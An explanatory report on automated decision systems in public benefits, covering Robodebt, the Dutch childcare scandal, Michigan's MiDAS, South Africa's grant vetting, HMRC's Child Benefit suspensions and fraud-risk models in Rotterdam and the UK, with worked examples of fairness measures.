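# Generative AI and automated decisions: surveillance, discrimination and exclusion of people least able to challenge them

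## What automated decisions are and who has trouble challenging them

Public authorities in many countries use software to help decide who receives benefits, social care or asylum, and whom to investigate for fraud. Broadly, an automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes so strongly that the official adds little. The legal definition is often narrower. Under UK data protection law, the term covers only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement, according to the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Decisions are borderline when an official looks at a computer's recommendation and nearly always agrees with it. Much of the argument about these systems concerns such cases, because governments usually keep a person at the end of the process.

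Critics say that automated decision systems deepen surveillance and discrimination, and that the people they harm are the least able to do anything about it. Testing these claims requires knowing which technology is involved, because news reports about "AI" in the benefits system can refer to four quite different ones.

### Four kinds of system

A rule-based system applies fixed rules that people have written, such as an income limit, and does not learn from data. If its designers get a rule wrong, the system applies the mistake to everyone in the same position. Spain uses a rule-based system called BOSCO to decide who gets help with energy bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, found at least two design flaws that made BOSCO reject people who legally qualified, including some widow's pension recipients whose income met the requirements. This account comes from *How AI-driven welfare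 systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe* by the European AI & Society Fund, which pays for some of Civio's work.

Data matching compares records that different bodies hold, to find people whose details disagree. The UK government's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* describes the comparison as an automated process that involves no decision, so a match is only a reason to look further, and the agency decides what to do next. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large-scale comparison of Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find parents who had moved abroad, and stopped payments before making enquiries. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, counts 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and estimates gross savings of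 £60 million, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The travel records were weak evidence that a parent had moved abroad. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who never boarded her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed hers because she was in intensive care.

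Eight thousand is about a third of the enquiries, a fraction that measures how far HMRC should have trusted a flag. It differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people whom a system flags. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, so an honest family's chance of being flagged was roughly one in 860.

A predictive model learns from past cases to give each person or claim a score. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, uses one to score new Universal Credit claimants' requests for advances, which are early payments (*Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP, 2025). Staff review the requests that the model scores as high risk and approve or decline them. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests, and that payments approved after review arrive a median of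 one day late. A high score means that a request resembles earlier ones that went wrong, and is not a finding about the person who made it. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department launched the tool in 2021 and was still using it in April 2026. By November, it was testing another model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

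Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. In public services it mostly means language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Agencies use them to summarise, draft, search or converse. In social care, for example, dozens of English local authorities are piloting tools that record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*).

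In benefits, the nearest case is Michigan's AI case reader, which checks applications for food assistance under the US programme SNAP before the state pays any benefits. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state told reporters the reader runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for both generative AI and other machine learning. The state also said that the reader does not process cases with "public-facing generative AI". Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, adds that the tool combines AI with rule-based indicators. It is therefore unclear how much of the checking a language model does. The tool reviewed 17,500 cases within three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, which is less than $9 a case. State officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly.

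### One case from application to appeal

Elena is an invented claimant who cleans offices in an English town. She speaks Romanian at home, reads English slowly and has injured her back. She applies for a benefit that depends on both her health and her income. The benefits office is also invented, and it has bought every tool on the market. Few real agencies, if any, would use all of these tools on one claim, but each resembles one in use somewhere.

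Elena fills in the form on her phone and uploads photographs of her payslips. Software reads the figures from the photographs, as it does in Michigan, but misreads a 3 as an 8. A data match with other agencies' records turns up an old address. Because of these two small errors, a predictive model scores her claim as high risk. Elena sees only "claim in progress" on her screen.

At the interview, a tool records the conversation. Elena explains that she can climb the stairs at work but then has to lie down. The AI-written summary lists her as able to climb stairs but omits that she has to lie down afterwards. An official who checks the summary for false statements will find none, and would have to go back to the recording to notice the omission.

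AI-written records sometimes contain outright inventions too. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied 17 local authorities, that they had caught "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking each document and others spent hours. Parker, who works at the institute, suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than these errors. She also acknowledges that the tools may produce notes as good as an overstretched social worker's own, or better. This is a fair point, since Elena's interviewer, typing from memory at six o'clock, might also have left out the lying down.

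The official now has the form, the summary and a request for extra checks, and she turns the claim down. A person has made the decision, as agencies from Michigan to the DWP promise, but she may not know how the case came to her. In the DWP's advances system, staff do not see a risk score or know that the model made the referral, and the department also mixes in control cases. This is a sensible guard against staff simply following the model, but a claimant who rings to ask why the office picked her may get no answer from the person handling her case.

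Elena's letter gives a deadline and a reason, that she does not meet the health conditions. It leaves out the payslip, the match, the score and the summary. Real claimants have similar trouble knowing what to ask about, and so do organisations with lawyers. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, filed a public records request for information about the state's case reader, complaining that there had been little public discussion of it.

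An appeal starts from the file, where the remark about the stairs is now evidence against Elena. To correct this, she has to find out that a recording exists, get hold of it and persuade someone to listen to it, all before the deadline and in her second language. If she gives up, the decision will appear in the office's statistics as undisputed.

### Surveillance, discrimination and exclusion

Writers on these systems often treat several harms as one, though one can easily occur without another. Surveillance means systematically gathering and comparing information about people to watch what they do. HMRC's travel check was surveillance of every family it covered, including those whose payments never stopped. The campaign charity Glitch says in *Welf(AI)re* that the less a person deals with the state, the fewer records public bodies are likely to hold on her, and the less they can track her.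 People who rely on benefits or social housing do not have that protection.

Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability. For example, Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authorities' childcare benefit system rated anyone without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without good justification. Part of Amnesty's complaint about Denmark concerns indirect discrimination. Fraud-control algorithms there treat "unusual" living arrangements, such as several generations under one roof, as a sign of risk, and a rule like that can fall mainly on migrant families without mentioning migration. The authority can try to justify the unequal burden by arguing that the rule finds real fraud.

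The DWP states in its fairness assessment that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010, although the Act's definition of race includes nationality.

Exclusion means that people who qualify for something do not get it, or lose it. It can happen without surveillance or discrimination, as the Spanish widows found, and without software. US states deny one in three SNAP applicants because they did not complete the process, not because they were ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025) estimates that claimants did not receive £4.9 billion they were eligible for that year, only £1.2 billion of it because of official error. Overpayments came to £9.5 billion.

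Which of those two sums an agency pursues depends partly on how errors are counted. Under a new US law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refused. One finance commentator raised the worry with Blake that a state could buy an AI tool, improve its error rate and still turn away families who qualify.

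### Who is least able to challenge a decision

A challenge is any attempt to get a decision corrected, from a phone call or an internal review to a tribunal or court. Challenging a decision is much harder for people with low literacy or few digital skills, people working in a second language, disabled people, people with insecure immigration status, and anyone who cannot pay for advice. Amnesty International UK notes that digital exclusion can change over time with health, income and living conditions. A claimant who coped with an online account last year may not cope during a relapse. People with insecure status face fear as well as practical obstacles. The Home Office now uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and a person waiting on a claim may well not challenge a decision for fear of annoying officials.

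The circumstances that qualify people for public benefits often make it harder for them to dispute a decision. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented Michigan residents falsely accused of benefit fraud, told Michigan Advance that people on benefits have the least access to legal help, and that some have no computer or cannot meet tight deadlines. She pointed out that people apply because they are already short of money.

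Administrative burden is researchers' term for the load that dealing with the state puts on a person. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into learning costs (finding out what exists and how to get it), compliance costs (forms, documents, time) and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. Moynihan told Kalena Thomhave in an interview for *The American Prospect* that "red tape" tends to refer to the rules themselves, whereas burden is about how people experience them. So a form that takes one parent an evening may be too much for another to complete.

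The Child Benefit match imposed all three costs. Parents received letters about holidays up to three years in the past and had to work out what HMRC suspected. They faced a 70-question form, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. They also had to prove that they had not emigrated, some while receiving no payments. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC then apologised, promised to shorten the form and agreed to give families a month to reply before any suspension. HMRC could make these changes and still use data matching, which fits the argument of Herd and Moynihan's later book. Its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, summarises the argument as saying that burdens result from deliberate policy choices and often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. "Deliberate" may be too strong for a badly planned form, but somebody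 did choose to suspend payments before giving families time to reply.

Promoters of AI note-taking also say it will reduce "administrative burden", but they mean staff paperwork, which can mislead. A tool can save a social worker an hour but add several hours of work for a claimant who has to find and correct its mistakes.

### The claim in four parts

The charge against these systems is really four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

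1. Automated systems widen surveillance of people who depend on the state.
2. They treat groups unequally.
3. Their results are harder for some people to challenge than for others.
4. Generative AI makes these problems worse.

Showing that surveillance has widened requires evidence that agencies now collect or compare data they used to leave alone. Showing unequal treatment requires comparing groups and judging whether their circumstances explain the gap. People with little money or limited English also struggled to challenge decisions that clerks made on paper, so proof that they struggle today does not show how much the software adds to the difficulty. A fair test of generative AI compares Elena's summary with the notes her interviewer would otherwise have typed, not with a perfect record.

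Evidence about one kind of automated system does not necessarily apply to another, because they fail in different ways. Australia's Robodebt scheme, probably the best-known failure, raised debts by averaging people's annual income under a fixed rule, so it is weak evidence about language models. A faulty rule affects everyone in the same position in the same way, so investigators who find the fault can in principle find all the victims, but a language model may omit a detail from one claimant's summary and include it in the next.

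Some lessons from older automated systems apply to newer ones. Critics in Michigan compare the new case reader with the unemployment system that the state introduced in 2013, which also averaged income and treated any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud. Those faults came from the system's rules, so they are a poor guide to what a newer tool will get wrong. But Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, told Michigan Advance that claimants could get a person to look at their case only by filing an appeal, and that even then nobody could explain how the system had reached its result. An agency can create the same problem with any kind of software.

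## Inquiries and court cases on benefit systems that failed

The fullest accounts of automated decisions going wrong come from courts, public auditors and official inquiries, because they can obtain internal documents that claimants and journalists rarely see. Five such cases come from Australia, the Netherlands, the United States, South Africa and the UK. None of them involved generative AI. In four, the software compared records and applied fixed rules. In the Dutch case, the tax authority also used a predictive model to choose whom to check.

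### Robodebt in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Using a method called income averaging, software spread a person's income from tax office records evenly across the fortnights of the period under review. It then compared each fortnight's share with the income the person had reported at the time to Centrelink, the benefits agency.

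For example, a fruit packer might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claim benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing and correctly reports no income. The tax office has only her total for the year, A$26,000, which the software divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, a simplified rate, the software calculates an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total, when she owes nothing.

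Averaging income is only reliable for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. A judge wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that it should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge that many people on benefits do casual, part-time or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the later public inquiry, warned about the method in 2017. He recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

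The method was also unlawful. To raise a debt, Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight, and an annual total cannot establish that, as a lawyer explains in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The department had used averaging before, but relying on it as the only evidence was unlawful.

Robodebt also moved the burden of proof to the claimant. Once the software had found a discrepancy, the government asked her to explain it, and if she did not, it needed no further evidence to decide that she owed the money. To disprove the debt, the fruit packer would need payslips or bank statements showing which fortnights she had worked. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might be looking for papers from a farm that had closed years before.

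Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and drew on bank accounts. Some people could not answer the scheme's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers identifying them often lapsed. A judge wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that many documented deaths were connected to these debts.

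The tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. These decisions could help the people who appealed, but the government kept using the method on everyone else, even though it also had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

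The class action began in November 2019. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging, promised refunds and agreed to pay a further A$112 million. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

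The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry the government set up in August 2022, then uncovered new evidence. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement they had won. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 orders and allowed a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which means the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. He also approved another A$475 million in compensation. He wrote that the scheme's lack of a legal basis certainly became clear by 2017, if it was not already clear in March 2015. The parties settled, so the misfeasance claim never went to trial. Within five years, the same court took a much harsher view of the scheme, largely because more documents had come out.

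About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, and the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The average share is about A$3,800 before deductions, which include A$35 million for the company that funded the later litigation. That company has appealed over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Payments should start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. In September, parliament passed a bill to stop the government recovering some of the money through other schemes (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

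The number who registered is less than a third of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, though the two groups do not match exactly. To register, people had to act on a notice from the government that had wrongly pursued them, which may have discouraged some of them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a predictive model to score applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation also found that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The model was separate from SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that a court halted in 2020.

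A high score led only to a check; it was the authority's all-or-nothing repayment rule that ruined families. If a parent received €12,000 in a year but could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the childcare bill, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. It could do the same over a missing signature. Demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused standard payment plans to parents it labelled as fraudulent or grossly negligent.

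A Dutch citizen picked at random by the authority would have faced the same repayment rule. Using nationality in the model therefore helps explain who was affected, but the repayment rule explains the severity of the punishment. Removing nationality would have made the selection fairer without changing that punishment. The model also did not select every victim. In one early case, a fraud team stopped payments to a few hundred parents because they used the same childminding agency.

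The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or with a migrant background. Parents who objected fared worse than their Australian counterparts because the courts sided with the authority. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until it reversed its position in October 2019, so before then parents could lose even with a good lawyer and a complete file.

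In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and it was still processing claims for further losses in 2025.

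### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. According to claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit that named the vendors as defendants, MiDAS sent people a questionnaire when the records disagreed, often to an online account, and automatically recorded a finding of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The claimants said many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in.

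A mismatch can be a sign of a wrong payment, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied, because the employer may have made a mistake or the claimant may have misread a form. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS inferred intent from a mismatch and a missed deadline. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum.

According to Overlap Podcast's *Digital qualified immunity* (2026), MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and when the state reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made without staff involvement, it found that 93 percent were wrong.

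Many of the accused first learned something was wrong when the state took their wages or tax refunds. When some of them sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the agency argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court largely rejected that argument, ruling that the time limit ran from when the state took the money. In 2022 it ruled that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. After years of litigation over whether the claimants could sue at all, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, seven years after it had stopped making automatic fraud findings.

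### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa launched the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with little or no income. The grant is now R370 a month (about US$23), well below the official food poverty line. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains how applicants were vetted in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as final.

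One test was whether money had arrived in the applicant's bank account. The software counted a deposit as income even if it was a loan from a cousin, or money that the applicant was holding for a neighbour who had no account. Robodebt made a similar error when it counted a share of the fruit packer's annual wages as income in a fortnight when she earned nothing. Both agencies relied on accurate figures that could not show whether the person had income at the time.

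Gaffley writes that the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and that the government cut the budget by billions of rands. The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The banking test is an obvious possible explanation for such a large fall in a country with mass unemployment. But the gap of more than 12 million between the target group and the recipients does not measure how many people the software wrongly excluded, because the rules on who qualified changed over the same period, some people found work, and others may never have applied.

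The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they put the rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases at 33 percent and the share of appeals that failed at 99 percent. Both figures come from one side in a lawsuit. The 99 percent could mean that nearly all the applicants had too much income, or that the appeal body repeated the original database check, which would make almost every appeal fail regardless of who was right. Appeals could only be made online, so the statistics leave out anyone without a phone or data.

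In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Judge Twala found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*). This implies that saving money through wrongful refusals was part of the system's purpose, rather than just the result of careless design.

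The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The finance minister argued that the Treasury would like to widen social assistance but "can't afford to do more" (Nemakonde (2026), in *Sassa SRD grant*). This is a serious argument about how generous a grant should be, but a weaker defence of the vetting, because a government that can afford only so many grants could openly set a lower income limit instead of treating loans as income.

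The judges asked whether online applications were fair to people who cannot afford a phone, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. The court reserved judgment. An appeal normally suspends a court order in South Africa, so the applicants who won in January 2025 have had to wait for the order to take effect.

### The UK's Child Benefit suspensions

HMRC's comparison of Child Benefit claims with travel records worked reasonably well at first. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone and dropped claimants who still had a job in the UK. Of the 3,656 enquiries HMRC opened, 61 percent involved someone who was ineligible, compared with about half in its other Child Benefit checks.

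The National Audit Office found that the experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The period of travel examined also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The matching still used flight records alone, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. Some parents came under suspicion over absences from before their child was born. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and operational staff had agreed at a workshop to drop the payroll check.

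HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment. That may be correct in law. But staff suspended payments in all 23,794 enquiries, without the main check that might have given them a reason not to. In the broader sense of the term, these suspensions were very close to automated decisions.

The latest official figures, which HMRC's chief executive gave to a parliamentary committee in September, show that HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible by 27 July 2026 (Marks, 2026). In figures from April, the National Audit Office listed 8,829 claimants confirmed as eligible and, separately, 5,327 whom HMRC had cleared through the payroll check after stopping their money. If only the 8,829 are counted, 37 percent of the flags were wrong and an honest family had about a one in 780 chance of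 losing its payments. On the full count, about 61 percent were wrong and the chance was about one in 480.

The picture changed a great deal while HMRC was working through the cases:

| Date | Confirmed eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
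| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

In December, more than nine in ten flags appeared to be wrong. That overstated the error rate, because families who could prove their case did so quickly while the other cases stayed open for months. HMRC had underestimated the error rate, predicting in an internal document obtained by The Detail that about 64 percent of the cases would turn out to be ineligible.

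Even the July figures may understate the errors, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that in January, 5,600 cases were still open in which claimants had not answered HMRC's letters or calls, and officials presumed that they had left the country. Many probably had, but a parent still in the UK who could not cope with 73 questions would look the same in the data as one who had emigrated. Since February, the ineligible total has fallen by about 300 as some people have successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

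The errors affected some groups more than others. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people who received enquiries (90 percent) were eligible. Many people there fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the flight records could not show their return. HMRC could reinstate employees' payments automatically from payroll data. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, that check does not cover people who are self-employed or on benefits, who make up most of the cases. They had to phone or send evidence.

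In the internal document, HMRC also defended stopping payments first, partly because this would prompt claimants to get in touch. It was probably right that it would, but this meant taking income from families to get a reply. HMRC gave up the practice within months, far sooner than in the other four cases. It repaid eligible families in full, and it restored the early payroll check when it resumed enquiries in March 2026. Almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July were ineligible, so about half of the flags are still wrong. Families who are wrongly flagged now have to deal with a letter and some paperwork.

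By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. It cited the low numbers of complaints and payouts as signs that claimants had not fared too badly. This is weak evidence, because people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and parents who had just proved that they lived in Britain may not have wanted to start another claim.

### What inquiries and court records can establish

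Inquiries and court cases are best at showing how these systems caused harm. Investigators could trace a single wrong debt from the tax record to the demand letter. A study of the software alone would miss that, in Australia, Michigan and the UK, its mistakes cost claimants money because the agency counted their failure to respond against them. Where an agency has to prove its case before it takes money, a bad data match only wastes an official's time. HMRC's second attempt is a rough test of this, since it uses much the same data and does less harm.

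Court and inquiry records are also good evidence of harm, and sometimes the only evidence of what officials knew. But the two Robodebt judgments show that these records can be incomplete. In 2021 the judge had the material the parties had put before him, which pointed to incompetence. A finding that officials did not know may mean only that nobody has yet examined the relevant emails.

Courts rule on legal questions, so they can block an accurate system or uphold one that is full of mistakes. In 2018 a judge blocked an Arkansas formula that cut home care for disabled and elderly people. According to the Overlap Podcast, the judge did so because the state had not told people the rules had changed, and the ruling did not depend on whether the formula was accurate.

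These cases cannot show how common such failures are. They came to light because they were very large or because somebody took a risk. Justice Murphy doubted that commercial funding would have been available for the first Robodebt action, and thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm had not agreed to be paid only if it won. Other wronged claimants may never have found such a firm. Successful data matches are also missing from this record, because they do not prompt inquiries.

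In 2024, an HMRC pilot stopped payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible, using the same suspend-first approach that caused an outcry a year later. There was no inquiry at the time. Officials rated the pilot a success, and by their own measure it was, because it caught more ineligible claimants than their other checks did. Harm like this can go unnoticed, so estimating how often these systems harm people requires examining the ones that have never caused a scandal.

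## Audits of systems that choose which claimants to investigate

An auditor with access to a model, or to records of whom it flagged, can check whether it picks out some groups more than others and how often it is wrong, even if the system has never caused a scandal. The most detailed audits of benefit systems examine predictive models that score claimants for the risk of fraud or error.

### How a model learns whom to suspect

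An agency builds a fraud-risk model from the records of claimants it has already investigated. Each record lists facts about the claimant, such as age, address and income, and whether investigators found a problem. Software looks for combinations of facts that tend to go with a problem, then scores other claimants by how closely they resemble those cases.

The agency has no labels for people it never investigated, so the model depends on whom officials chose to investigate in the past and how they chose them. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues imagine a city that finds some cases through anonymous tips and others by checking a whole group, such as all the young men on benefits in one neighbourhood. If tips turn up more fraud per case, and most women are investigated because of tips, the model will learn that women are risky, even though the only difference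 is how officials found them.

Heavy past scrutiny of a group doesn't always raise its risk scores. If officials check every young man in a neighbourhood, most of the young men in the records will probably be innocent, and the model may learn to give young men low scores.

The labels can also be wrong. If investigators faulted migrants for paperwork problems that they overlooked in other people, the model will rate migrants as a higher risk.

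### Measures of fairness and why they conflict

In a hypothetical town with 10,000 claimants, 2,000 speak a foreign language at home. In both language groups, 5 percent of claims are wrongful, and the town's model flags half of them. It also flags 20 percent of the honest foreign-language speakers and 10 percent of the other honest claimants.

| | Foreign-language speakers | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
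| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongful claims flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 380 | 760 |
| Share flagged | 21.5% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 12% | 21% |

The share flagged is the proportion of a group that the model selects, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the proportion of honest people it flags, which for foreign-language speakers is 380 of 1,900, or 20%. Precision is the proportion of flags that are correct, which for the same group is 50 of 430, or about 12%. Comparing only the number of honest people flagged can mislead when groups differ in size. The model flags twice as many honest people in the larger group, but that group is four times the size.

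Foreign-language speakers fare worse on all three measures. If the town could halve the false positive rate for foreign-language speakers and still catch half of their wrongful claims, all three measures would be equal for the two groups. But this is possible only because wrongful claims are equally common in both groups.

Suppose instead that 10 percent of the foreign-language speakers' claims are wrongful, and the town has brought their false positive rate down to 10 percent. The model now catches 100 of their 200 wrongful claims and flags 180 of their 1,800 honest claimants. Its precision is 36 percent for foreign-language speakers and still 21 percent for everyone else, so a flag on anyone else is more likely to be a mistake. To make precision equal, the town would have to flag 380 honest foreign-language speakers, which would push their false positive rate back up to 21 percent.

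The general formula is precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of claims that are wrongful, t is the share of those that the model catches, and f is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same t and f but different b, precision will also differ, unless the model never flags an honest person. An agency therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal precision. The false positive rate matters most to honest claimants, while precision matters more to officials deciding how far to trust a flag.

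### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a predictive model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Investigators checked documents in some cases and visited people's homes in others, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

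Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain a model like this and published their results with the magazine WIRED in 2023. Rotterdam gave them the code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. The city sent charts instead, but the web file containing them also included the training data, without names.

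Braun and colleagues then ran counterfactual tests, which change one trait and keep everything else the same. For example, they made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. The same people were 2.2 times as likely to do so with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a single Dutch man.

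These figures show what affected the model's output, but not how often it was wrong about each group. The journalists never got the labels recording who had broken the rules, so they could not calculate precision or false positive rates. If parents with money troubles did make more reporting mistakes, even an accurate model would flag them more often.

Rotterdam evaluated its own model and found it only 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. In random checks, the city found some breach of the rules in about 21 percent of cases, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the people the model picked had done nothing wrong. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and the youngest people scored highest.

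The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had suggested the same. It had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias, and it agreed that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. In 2023 the city was working on a replacement and would not share details.

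Of the dozens of cities the journalists approached, only Rotterdam gave them this much access. In Sweden, a 2024 investigation by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners found that the Social Insurance Agency's model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. French campaigners were taking the fund to court over claims that the model discriminates against disabled and low-income people, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

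### The UK's model for benefit advances

The DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, the early payments to new claimants, is the UK system with the most published evidence about fairness. The department released little until pressed. Under freedom of information rules, it gave the Public Law Project, a legal charity, an early analysis that found statistically significant disparities but "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). A committee of MPs then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

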